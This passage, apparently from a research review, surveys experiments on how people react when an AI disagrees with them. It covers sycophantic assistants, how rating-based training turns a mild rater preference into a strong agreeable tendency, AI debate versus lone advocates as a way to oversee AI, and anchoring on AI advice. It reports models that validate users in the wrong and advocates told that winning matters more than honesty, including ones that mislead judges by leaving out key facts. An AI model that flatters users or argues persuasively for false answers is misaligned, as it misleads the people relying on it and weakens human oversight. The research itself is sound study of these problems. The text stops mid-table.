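People do both, and their response seems to depend largely on what the AI offers along with its disagreement. Specific evidence from an AI can weaken even firmly held beliefs about facts, whereas an AI that takes the other side of a dilemma may leave people as sure as before. People also tend to like an AI less when it disagrees with them, which gives companies that train on user ratings a reason to make their assistants agreeable.

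Experiments differ in what they count as reconsidering. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) sorts the effects of an AI's answer into five categories. Suppose a user is 80% sure that a product will be ready by 1 March, and the AI says it won't be. If the user ends at 40%, the belief has flipped. At 65% it has weakened, at 80% it is unchanged, and at 90% the user has moved away from the AI's position ("deviation"). The fifth category, reinforcement, is for users who become more confident because the AI agrees with them.

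An experimenter who records only which side people take will miss a user whose confidence drops from 80% to 65% after the AI objects. Recording confidence as well still can't distinguish a user who ignores the objection from one who asks the testers, learns that they have fixed the problem, and stays at 80% for a good reason.

### What one-to-one experiments found

Atamer, Pinto and colleagues (2026) reported the result closest to dismissal, in a study of 482 US adults facing dilemmas with no right answer. People became more confident when an AI agreed with them but not significantly less confident when it disagreed, and they saw a disagreeing AI as more machine-like. If this asymmetry is general, a user who asked ten AIs about a hard choice and heard five agree and five disagree would end up more confident despite having learned very little.

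By contrast, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that an opposing chatbot changed many people's minds. The researchers asked 83 students whether economic growth helps environmental protection. Each student then spent about five minutes with a chatbot that always disagreed, always agreed, or gave one argument for each side. All three chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, an outdated model. Of the students who talked to the opposing chatbot, 59% changed their answer, compared with 31% for the balanced one and 33% for the agreeing one.

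Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. A third of students changed their answer even after a chatbot had agreed with everything they said, so some of the changes after disagreement probably had little to do with the disagreement.

Students trusted the opposing chatbot less, rating it 4.56 out of 7, compared with 5.49 for the balanced one and 5.17 for the agreeing one. Two of its 27 users complained that it changed its opinion. A chatbot that always opposes the user has to switch sides once it persuades them, which makes it look unreliable.

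The chatbots also seem to have affected the students' next conversation, in which a person secretly following a script disagreed with them. Students who had used the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of their exchanges with this person, compared with 31% for students who had used the opposing one. In written comments, the opposing chatbot's group more often praised the person's reasoning, while the other group tended to mention friendliness. Perhaps a few minutes of opposition made students pay more attention to arguments, although the comments come from small groups.

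In an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, published online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, 438 people talked to a chatbot about a relationship problem of their own. The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"; Lee, 2026) reports that people with a challenging chatbot wrote longer replies, explained their thinking more fully and felt they had learned more. People with a validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. A third group used a popular chatbot with no special instructions, which had much the same effects as the validating one.

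Hall and Hart treat the longer replies as a sign that people were thinking harder. That is plausible, but people can write at length to defend a decision as well as to rethink it.

In practice, assistants that disagree when they see a problem are more common than assistants that oppose the user automatically. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, told GPT-5.4-mini to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user gave new evidence or a valid reason to reconsider. They compared this "objective" version with the unmodified model and two flattering versions. Each of 200 people discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions.

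The researchers found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions, but people who talked to the objective version were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the unmodified model. They also rated it less respectful and less satisfying than any other version. However, it was the most accurate version when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer on factual questions, answering 81.9% correctly compared with 59.6% for the unmodified model.

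| Experiment | Subject | Effect of disagreement on thinking | Effect on people's view of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atamer and colleagues | Dilemmas with no right answer | No significant fall in confidence | Seemed more machine-like |
| Song and colleagues | Growth and the environment | More people changed their answer | Less trust |
| Hall and Hart | People's own relationship problems | Longer, fuller replies and more felt learning | Less liked than a validating chatbot |
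| Naveed and Fain | Three policies | No more changes of opinion, but more losses of confidence | Seemed less respectful and satisfying |

### Does arguing back help?

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports that people argue less with an AI than with a person. Tomaino and a colleague had an AI try to change people's minds while presenting itself either as an AI or as a human. People who thought they were talking to a human disagreed more openly, used more words like "but" and "however", and gave more reasons for their own view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI mostly listened and were persuaded more. These results cast doubt on the hope, held by supporters of provocation, that a firm position will give users something to argue with.

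Tomaino suggests that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in arguing with a machine whose position seems fixed. Arguing also makes people search for reasons to support what they already think, which strengthens their view. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, participants argued more and the AI's advantage over an apparent human shrank. The same happened when participants were trying to persuade their partner. The AI lost its advantage when it sent a message that nobody could answer.

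This is a problem for designers who want users to think well. An assistant that gets users to argue provokes scrutiny, but it may also harden their opinions, as the labelled devil's advocate seems to have done in Nemeth's early experiment. Users who listen instead may change their minds without checking anything.

Researchers could read the replies to learn whether people reconsider or dismiss the challenge. The challenge did what its designers would want if Hall and Hart's participants used their longer replies to consider their partner's side, rather than mainly to list reasons they had been right all along.

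### What makes an AI's objection persuasive?

The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment on belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists have thought almost immune to argument. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked 1,290 US adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 summarized each belief in a statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The AI then argued against the belief in a live conversation, and participants rated their confidence again.

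In the standard version, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6. The researchers also tested versions that each changed one feature of the conversation.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
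| AI told to be brief | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the standard one. In it, the AI still told people the theory was false, but it relied on stories, comparisons and appeals to feeling. About nine in ten of its opening messages asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation on average, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Disagreement without evidence, even when sympathetic, therefore had much less effect than disagreement with evidence.

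Calling the conversation a debate did not detectably weaken the effect. A moderate loss remains possible, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points. The researchers' 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall 3.6 points smaller than in the standard version to one 4.9 points larger. The debate label changed only what participants expected, so we can't infer from this result how they would have reacted to a ruder or more stubborn AI.

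Most people who reconsidered did not switch sides. Among those who began above the midpoint of the scale, only 16.5% ended below it after the standard conversation. Costello and colleagues would have missed most of the change if they had recorded only whether each person thought their theory was true or false.

A second experiment, with GPT-5.2 and 903 people, included a comparison group who talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 1.4 points in that group, compared with 14.6 points after the standard conversation. A single tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points, so people can reconsider a good deal even without a chance to reply.

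Distrust didn't prevent the effect either. Pooling this experiment with two earlier ones, the researchers estimated that the conversation lowered belief by 10.7 points even among people with fairly low trust in AI, and by more among people with higher trust. The loss of trust that Song and colleagues measured may therefore reduce an opposing chatbot's influence, but that doesn't mean users will ignore it.

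Costello and colleagues also cite a study in which people reduced their conspiracy beliefs about as much when they thought they were talking to a human expert. In Tomaino's study, by contrast, an apparent human was less persuasive. Perhaps the urge to argue matters less when detailed evidence comes from an apparent expert, because people have less to say against it.

### Why might the results conflict?

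Differences in topic could partly explain why these studies' results differ. A conspiracy theory depends on claims about what happened, and an AI may know facts that count against them. A dilemma can depend on which of two values matters more, and an AI has no special knowledge of that. In a relationship problem, the user usually knows far more about the people involved than the AI does. Users could reasonably give an AI's disagreement little weight on dilemmas and relationship problems.

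Song and colleagues' topic falls somewhere in between because it has no agreed answer, but facts about pollution and technology are relevant to it. The researchers point out that few participants would have felt the topic was part of their identity or considered themselves experts on it, so the chatbot may have seemed knowledgeable. Song and colleagues would expect opinions to change less on religion or party politics.

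However, the topic can't be the whole explanation, because a language model's arguments led many older adults to reverse their judgements on the trolley dilemmas, which have no agreed answer either. The quality of the AI's reasons may matter more. The evidence for its effect is stronger, because Costello and colleagues varied it while keeping the topic the same. But they removed facts, sources and reasoned argument together, so it isn't clear which of these mattered most. We also don't know whether better reasons would have changed people's minds in Atamer and colleagues' study.

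The studies also used different measures. Naveed and Fain found an effect on confidence, but would have found nothing if they had counted only changes of opinion. Their AI disagreed only when it found reason to, whereas Song and colleagues' chatbot disagreed every time. Participants in the conspiracy experiment started out very confident, so their confidence had plenty of room to fall.

One experiment could test both main explanations by varying the topic and the quality of the reasons independently. Participants would state a view on a factual question or on a dilemma. The AI would then disagree and give no reasons, general reasons, or specific facts that participants could check. Other participants would instead get an AI that agreed or discussed something unrelated, to show how much people's answers change without disagreement.

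Better reasons should move people on factual questions whether the quality of evidence or the topic matters. On dilemmas, they should move people if the quality of evidence matters, but have little effect if the topic does. The researchers would have to record people's confidence, which side they took and whether they looked anything up. They would also need a large sample, because detecting differences half as big as those Costello and colleagues could detect would take about four times as many people in each group.

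An experiment on whether people reconsider when an AI disagrees should include some AI objections that are wrong. Costello and colleagues' AI always argued against a conspiracy theory, so their results can't show whether people would resist an equally detailed case for a false belief.

### Which style do people choose?

An assistant that challenges people can't help them much if they stop using it. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled AIs, in random order. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the AI that affirmed their views, well above the third expected by chance.

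People who chose the sycophantic AI were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Many users therefore seem to recognise the value of a challenge but still want something else when they talk about their own lives. However, 227 of the 500 users chose one of the other two AIs, so a company that offered only the sycophantic style would ignore the preferences of nearly half of them.

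A longer experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues found little sign that people warm to a challenging AI as they get used to it. It followed 1,364 people for three weeks, and those with an AI discussed personal topics with it every other day. Throughout, people with the sycophantic AI felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful than people with the challenging one did. They also felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging AI, though not significantly more than people with the neutral one.

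*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 language models to political questions. The raters trusted neutrally worded answers more and were more willing to use a model that gave such answers. But the models had no information about the raters' own opinions, so the study didn't compare neutral answers with answers that agreed with the rater.

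Other results suggest that people punish disagreement more than they reward extra flattery, at least on public issues. Students in Song and colleagues' study trusted the balanced chatbot about as much as the agreeing one. Naveed and Fain's participants did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the unmodified model. But the unmodified model was already fairly sycophantic, agreeing with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on one test of opinions, compared with 54.8% for the objective version. Making it more agreeable may have added little that people noticed.

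### How do preferences affect training?

Companies commonly train assistants by showing people pairs of replies and asking which is better. They use the answers to build a "reward model", a program that gives each reply a score, and then train the assistant to write replies that score highly. In the standard method, the scores of replies A and B, written *r*(A) and *r*(B), predict how often people will prefer A:

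chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Suppose two replies are equally accurate, but A agrees with the user and B doesn't, and raters choose A 60% of the time. The formula then puts A's score about 0.41 above B's. Training usually also penalises the assistant for moving away from its earlier behaviour, with a strength β. If training works perfectly, it multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by e^(0.41/β). If the assistant originally wrote each reply half the time and β is 0.1, it ends up writing A about 98% of the time.

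Real training doesn't reach this ideal exactly, and companies choose different penalties. But the example shows how a mild preference among raters can become a very strong tendency in a model. Raters who value accuracy can counteract this if they can tell which reply is more accurate, which is hard with personal advice or when someone rates a forecast about 1 March in January.

As evidence that this happens in practice, Lee cites a 2023 Anthropic study and OpenAI's May 2025 account of what went wrong with GPT-4o. Cheng and colleagues describe two more ways users' preferences can increase sycophancy. People who trust a sycophantic model may use it more, and companies have little reason to remove a trait that keeps people coming back.

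Their own experiments show why satisfaction is a poor guide to good advice. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI. Those with a sycophantic AI rated its replies 9% higher in quality than those with a non-sycophantic one. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Training an AI on these ratings would reward replies that made people less willing to consider their own part in the conflict.

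Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 widely used models on posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, 51% of the models' responses described the poster as not at fault. Cheng told Stanford University (2026) that "by default, AI advice does not tell people that they're wrong". Newer models may do better on those posts, but Hall and Hart's comparison suggests that at least one popular chatbot still tends to validate users.

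Changing a model's behaviour seems easier than changing what people reward. Lee reports that in a Georgia Tech simulation, an instruction not to simply agree cut the number of replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%. Naveed and Fain's objective version also needed only written instructions. A company that adopts such instructions still risks lower ratings, and perhaps fewer users.

Asking for some ratings later could reduce that risk. A manager who has promised customers a 1 March date may prefer an assistant that says "It will be ready". By 2 March, the manager can see which assistant gave the better warning. Late ratings wouldn't work as well for relationship advice, where people may never find out how things would have gone if they had apologised.

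## Is one strong advocate as useful as two opposed ones?

Two opposed advocates seem more useful than one who argues a randomly assigned side. In the two most relevant experiments, people who read both sides corrected about as many of their mistakes as people who read only one, but gave up far fewer right answers. However, a lone assistant that argues for the answer it thinks is right could well do better than a debate if it is usually right.

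### How the two formats work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AIs that know more than they do. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides between them. If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, the AI with the true answer should usually win, even if the judge could not have found that answer alone. Most researchers study debate as a way to supervise or train AI, but their experiments also show how people's judgement changes when they hear one side or both.

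A typical experiment has four steps:

1. The judge sees a question with two possible answers, one of them right, and says which seems right and how confident they are.
2. In a debate, each AI argues for the answer the researchers assigned to it. Over about three rounds, the AIs attack each other's arguments, and the judge can often ask questions.
3. In the lone-advocate version ("consultancy"), a single AI argues for an answer picked at random, so it is wrong about half the time.
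4. The judge answers again.

A debate about the 1 March launch would give the user a case for readiness and a case against it, while a lone advocate would give only one of them, chosen by coin toss.

### When debate helped and when it didn't

Early results were mixed. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about a text, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

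Judges did better with longer debates. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. The debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between humans and 74% after hearing a lone human advocate. Lone advocates for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time.

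When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate lost its advantage. Judges were 78% accurate with debate and 80% with a lone advocate. GPT-4 was bad at lying, and judges did better when the lone advocate argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), perhaps because its clumsy lies revealed which side it was on. Today's models are much stronger, so this result is a poor guide to how they would perform.

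Akbir Khan and colleagues tested stronger and weaker AI advocates in 2024. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, report that judges in that study agreed more often with stronger lone advocates, which made the judges less accurate. Debates between stronger models improved their accuracy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared the formats across many tasks with AIs as judges. Debate beat the lone advocate, but when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

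AI judges may be poor substitutes for human ones. In a study by Carro and colleagues, human judges' accuracy improved after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

### What the newer experiments found

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States to judge claims about COVID-19, including one about whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease, and half thought the virus was man-made and doubted vaccines and masks. GPT-4o, given sources to cite, argued either as a single advocate or as two opposed ones, and the researchers analysed 448 sessions of each format.

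Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a lone advocate lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate also improved their Brier score (lower is better) from 0.272 to 0.231, but a lone advocate worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Judges who heard a lone advocate would have scored better, at 0.25, if they had given 50% confidence to every answer.

All 68 participants in Rahman and colleagues' study judged lone advocates first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful, which may account for some of debate's advantage.

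Carro and colleagues avoided the practice problem by having each person judge only once. The study included 507 people across five experiments, but the direct comparison involved 92 who read a debate and 80 who questioned a lone advocate. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar science and technology, such as quantum computers and "mirror" molecules. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a lone advocate left it roughly unchanged (51.25% before and 48.75% after).

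The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. The gap in final accuracy could also be due to chance, given the size of the groups. A fairer comparison separates people who started out right from those who started out wrong. The counts below are reconstructed from the percentages in the two papers.

| Experiment | Format | Wrong first answers that became right | Right first answers that became wrong |
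|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 45% (74 of 165) | 15% (43 of 283) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Lone advocate | 46% (79 of 173) | 31% (85 of 275) |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 35% (19 of 54) | 11% (4 of 38) |
| Carro and colleagues | Lone advocate | 41% (16 of 39) | 44% (18 of 41) |

Debate corrected no more mistakes than a lone advocate did, but people who saw a debate gave up far fewer right answers (last column). If two groups started with 50% of answers right and changed their minds at the rates in Carro and colleagues' study, the debate group would end at about 62% and the lone-advocate group at about 49%.

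In the COVID-19 experiment, debate's advantage over a lone advocate went mostly to people with mainstream views. With a lone advocate, their accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56%, while sceptics' accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. Sceptics' final accuracy was only 4.7 points higher with debate, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps people who usually accept expert opinion are also quicker to accept an AI that cites sources, but the experiment didn't test this.

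### What did the judges know about the advocate?

Someone who knows that a coin toss picked the AI's side has little reason to treat its position as evidence. But an AI that argues one side without being labelled as an advocate can seem to be giving its own conclusion. A debate partly solves this problem, because anyone can see that two AIs on opposite sides can't both be right.

The judges in Michael and colleagues' study knew about the coin toss because they also served as advocates. They said lone advocates were considerably harder to judge than debates, because they couldn't tell whether an advocate was lying or hiding something.

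The newer studies are less clear about what judges knew. Rahman and colleagues describe guidelines on how to engage with the arguments, but in their account of the procedure they don't mention telling judges that the advocate's side was random. Carro and colleagues told debate readers which statement each debater was arguing for, but they don't print the instructions for people who questioned a lone advocate.

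In one of Rahman and colleagues' transcripts, a judge questioned the advocate's argument but still ended up wrong, and seems to have taken the advocate at its word. The judge started out 75% confident in a true claim, that researchers had shown air conditioning to carry droplets containing the coronavirus. The advocate, assigned to argue that the claim was false, mentioned a study of an outbreak in a Chinese restaurant but blamed the direction of the airflow. The judge then asked the right question, whether air conditioners recirculate air that can contain the virus. The advocate conceded that they recirculate air but insisted there was little evidence that they spread infection. The judge finished 100% confident that the claim was false and explained, "I agree with AI".

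So part of debate's advantage in these studies may come from revealing the AI's role rather than from the second set of arguments. Researchers could test this by clearly telling some of the judges who hear only one advocate that the AI's side was assigned at random. Michael and colleagues' results suggest that telling judges wouldn't be enough, because skilled human advocates often fooled judges who knew about the random assignment.

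### Why would a second advocate help?

A lone advocate can mislead people without saying anything false. An advocate arguing that a project will be ready on 1 March could describe the finished core features in detail and never mention that testing had been delayed twice. A user who doesn't know about the delays can't ask about them, but an opposing advocate would have a strong reason to bring them up. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of judges' mistakes with lone human advocates, the judge had failed to get key evidence from an advocate for the wrong answer.

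An opponent can also make true claims more believable. If one AI says the core features work and the other disputes everything else, the user has some reason to believe that they work. Michael and colleagues suggest this is why their debaters needed less quoted evidence than lone advocates did. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0.

Hearing both sides may also keep people from becoming too sure. In Carro and colleagues' study, a lone advocate raised average confidence from 57% to 73% without improving accuracy. Debate raised confidence less, from 58% to 68%, and accuracy rose too.

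Some of these benefits might not require the advocates to answer each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes a condition called "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer and neither side replies to the other. Comparing it with debate shows how much the rebuttals add. Recchia and colleagues note that double consultancy was the strongest of that study's alternatives to debate. This result is useful for designers because an assistant can easily put two short opposing cases in one reply.

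The amount of text may also matter. Carro and colleagues limited each AI to 100 words per turn, so judges saw up to 600 words of argument in a debate and up to 300 from a lone advocate. Michael and colleagues avoided this problem by doubling the lone advocate's limit, and debate between humans still did better.

### Should an assistant always argue against the user?

Rahman and colleagues' results allow a rough answer. Their lone advocates argued against the judge's first answer in 223 sessions. When the judge had been wrong, 74.7% of answers became right. When the judge had been right, only 49.3% stayed right. If those rates held for a user who is right a share *q* of the time, and the AI always took the other side, the user would end up with:

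final accuracy = 0.493*q* + 0.747(1 − *q*)

This equals *q* when *q* = 0.747 / 1.254, or about 0.60. So an AI that always opposed its users would help only those who are right less than about 60% of the time. Someone who starts with 50 right answers out of 100 would end with 62, while someone who starts with 80 would end with 54. The judges in these sessions started at 62.8%, just above the break-even point, and fell to 58.7%.

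The threshold is about 56% for the judges with mainstream views and 65% for the sceptics. Even if every session were independent, sampling error alone could put the overall figure anywhere from about 55% to 65%. It also depends on several assumptions:

- **The rates don't change with the user's knowledge.** This can't be true across the whole range, because the formula implies that people who know more end up with worse answers. Experts probably hold on to right answers better than these judges did, which would raise the threshold for them.
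- **The questions are equally hard to settle.** The researchers chose claims whose true and false versions would both seem plausible to non-experts. People should be harder to talk out of right answers on easier questions.
- **Users don't adapt.** The advocates in the experiment agreed with the judge about half the time. A user who noticed that an assistant always disagreed might stop listening to it.
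- **Both kinds of mistake are equally bad.** They aren't for a manager who would lose a major customer by missing the March date.

A label saying that the AI is playing a role wouldn't necessarily change the 60% break-even point. If the label makes people half as likely to switch, whether they started out right or wrong, the harm and the benefit both shrink by half. The label raises the break-even point only if it helps people tell good objections from bad ones.

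### What if the lone advocate argues for its own answer?

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises the earlier experiments as showing that judges are less accurate with a lone advocate, or "consultant", than with a debate "when the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time". Few people would use an assistant that argued for the wrong answer that often. Researchers choose this baseline partly to keep the comparison even and partly to test the worst case, in which an AI can't be trusted. Rahman and colleagues even told their advocates that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty".

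The same data give a rough idea of how a more reliable advocate would do. Judges who started at 61.4% would have ended at about 84% if the advocate had always argued for the right answer, and at about 38% if it had always argued for the wrong one. An advocate that was right 70% of the time would therefore bring them to about 70%, the same as debate did, and one that was right 90% of the time to about 79%.

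This estimate probably somewhat overstates how useful a lone advocate is. It assumes that the AI is no more likely to be wrong on questions that people also find hard, and that it is no more convincing when it believes a wrong answer than when it has to defend one. Still, it shows that debate's advantage depends on how far people can trust a single AI. Two advocates are most valuable when the assistant is unsure, or when its makers have reason to doubt its honesty.

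Recchia and colleagues tested a situation closer to everyday use. They gave 192 people four difficult questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question an AI that they knew was usually but not always right. Its own answers were right on three of the four questions. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers.

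People who read both arguments ended up right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't. That difference could be due to chance, and neither group beat the AI's own 75%. Reading both sides made people move less towards the AI's answer, and they were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. But their stated confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329 (lower is better).

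### False balance and other limits

False balance means giving two sides equal room when the evidence strongly favours one, which makes a settled question look open. Debate risks this because it gives each side the same number of words and an AI arguing as well as it can.

For example, one debate in Carro and colleagues' materials was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely funded research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. The first AI pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The second had to argue as if nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This was useful for the experiment, but an assistant asked the same question should just tell the user that Concorde flew.

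A debate can also hide how lopsided the evidence is. Rahman and colleagues, who gave their AIs sources for both sides of each claim, found factual sources easily but often had to search unreliable websites for support for the false side. That difficulty was a clue to the truth, but judges who saw citations from both AIs had no way of noticing it.

The rates in the table suggest that debate helps people who would otherwise be right less than about 75% of the time, while an AI that always disagrees helps only those who would be right less than 60% of the time. People would surely be harder to mislead on plain questions than on these. But a user who is already right on 95 of 100 questions has little to gain. If debates corrected 45% of the five mistakes, or about two, they would do net harm if they also led the user to abandon just three of the 95 right answers.

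An assistant could reduce false balance by adding its own estimate after the two cases, for example "I'd put the first at 95%". Without an estimate, the user can't tell which side the assistant favours, because it would have argued both sides whatever it thought. (How well an AI argues may also depend on which side it believes.) However, some users would skip the arguments and copy the estimate.

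Wrong answers can also win debates. After reading a debate, 42% of Carro and colleagues' participants still chose the false statement. Across several of their experiments, debate readers who reported at least 85% confidence were right only 75% of the time. Some failures seem fixable. In a third of the mistaken debate verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after switching sides. In 46%, the debater with the right answer had failed to use important evidence. A more capable AI might not miss that evidence, but it would also be better at defending a wrong answer.

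Discussion doesn't seem to correct these errors. When some of Carro and colleagues' participants discussed a debate in small groups, their accuracy stayed at about 62%, while their confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Voting looked more promising. The researchers took the separate answers of people who had read the same debate and grouped them in threes. The majority was right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. A team deciding on a launch date might therefore do well to read both cases and vote before discussing them.

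Debates also take time. Sessions in the COVID-19 experiment averaged about 11 minutes per claim in both formats. That is not long to spend on a launch date that customers will rely on, but few people would spend it on every question they ask an assistant.

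## How far do people anchor on a position the AI has stated?

People often move a good part of the way towards a position an AI has stated, even after giving their own answer. This can be reasonable, because the AI may know more than they do. But people seem to follow an inaccurate AI about as readily as an accurate one unless they find out how often it is right. Telling them which side the AI has instructions to argue for can halve its effect, and a detailed correction can reverse the effect.

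### Two explanations of anchoring

The best-known demonstration of anchoring uses a number unrelated to the question. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then what the percentage was. People who saw 10 guessed 25%, and people who saw 65 guessed 45%. Collins (2025) explains in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* that a wheel makes a good test because a random number contains no information about the answer. Any effect it has on people's guesses is therefore an error.

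Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the anchor and adjust. Adjusting takes effort, so people stop at the first answer that seems plausible. A user who hears that a product is 90% likely to be ready by 1 March might come down to 80% and stop there because that seems believable, although they would have said 60% without hearing a figure first.

In the late 1990s the psychologists Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed a different account, selective accessibility, in which checking whether an anchor could be right brings to mind evidence that fits it. The same user would think about the finished core features and forget that testing has slipped twice.

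The best remedy may depend on which account is right. If people stop adjusting too soon, more time or a stronger motive to be accurate should help. If the anchor has shaped what they remember, they may only use extra time to think of more evidence for the same side, so they need a prompt to look for evidence on the other. In 2000 Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer found that a suggested price had less effect on car experts' valuations of a used car when the experts had to give reasons why the price might be wrong.

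### Does extra time weaken an AI's pull?

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested in two experiments whether giving people more time reduces anchoring. Participants predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using facts such as past failures and absences, and saw an AI's prediction for each student. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases that matched that figure. The AI was much less accurate during the test.

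In the first experiment, 47 people had between 10 and 25 seconds per student. The researchers had reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions, choosing cases that people should have been able to judge for themselves. People rejected 48% of these predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. This fits the idea that adjusting takes effort, but the trend was only just statistically significant.

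The second experiment, with 479 people, was less encouraging. The AI was right about 60% of the time and so were people working alone, partly because they could see three useful facts that the AI lacked. When the AI was both wrong and unsure, people working alone got 61.8% of cases right. People who saw its prediction and had a fixed 18 seconds for every case got 36.4% right. Giving people 25 seconds on the cases where the AI was unsure raised this only to 37.5%. Accuracy reached 43.8% when people were also shown that the AI's confidence was low, so the confidence label may have helped more than the extra time.

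Having money at stake doesn't reliably help either. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment with film questions, access to the AI raised people's confidence by about 46 points when they had no money at stake and by about 36 when they did. The money didn't significantly change how much accuracy they lost. But this is a weak test of the effort account, because people who don't remember the colour of a uniform in a film can't recall it by trying harder.

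### When is following an AI a bias?

Collins objects that the participants in Rastogi and colleagues' study weren't biased. The researchers had told them that the AI was 85% accurate, and practice had confirmed it. To do as well as unaided people when the AI was wrong, they would have had to ignore its predictions. Collins also points out that people with the AI did much better than unaided people when it was right. Overall accuracy was about 61 or 62% in every group.

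The objection seems right about this experiment. Someone who gets about 62% of cases right alone and believes an AI gets 85% right should copy the AI's answer unless they are unusually sure of their own. The participants relied on the AI more than its true accuracy justified, but not more than the accuracy the researchers had claimed would justify.

Collins goes further and argues that people more often move too little towards an AI's answer than too much. Collins's evidence includes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two did alone. That shows people often use advice badly, but it can't show that they underuse it, because a team can fall short of its better member either by rejecting good advice or by accepting bad advice.

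To identify anchoring, researchers need to compare the weight people give an AI's advice with the weight its accuracy warrants. Many measure only the weight people give. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, calls weight of advice one of the most widely used measures of this kind. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people making forecasts gave a weight of 0.65 to one AI's advice and 0.55 to both a second AI's and a human expert's. These estimates are imprecise, and a second method of calculation gave lower ones, such as 0.41 for the second AI. Neither method measures whether people moved further toward the advice than its accuracy warranted.

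Suppose a manager thinks testing will take 20 more days and an AI says 30. The manager's estimates are typically off by 10 days, neither party tends to guess high or low, and their errors are unrelated. If *U* is the user's typical error and *A* is the AI's, the weight on the AI's figure that makes the average squared error smallest is:

warranted weight = *U*² / (*U*² + *A*²)

A manager who gives the AI a weight of 0.65 ends at 26.5 days. The table shows whether that is too far.

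| AI's typical error | Warranted weight | Best final estimate | A manager at 26.5 days has moved | Manager's typical error at weight 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.80 | 28 days | 1.5 days too little | 4.8 days |
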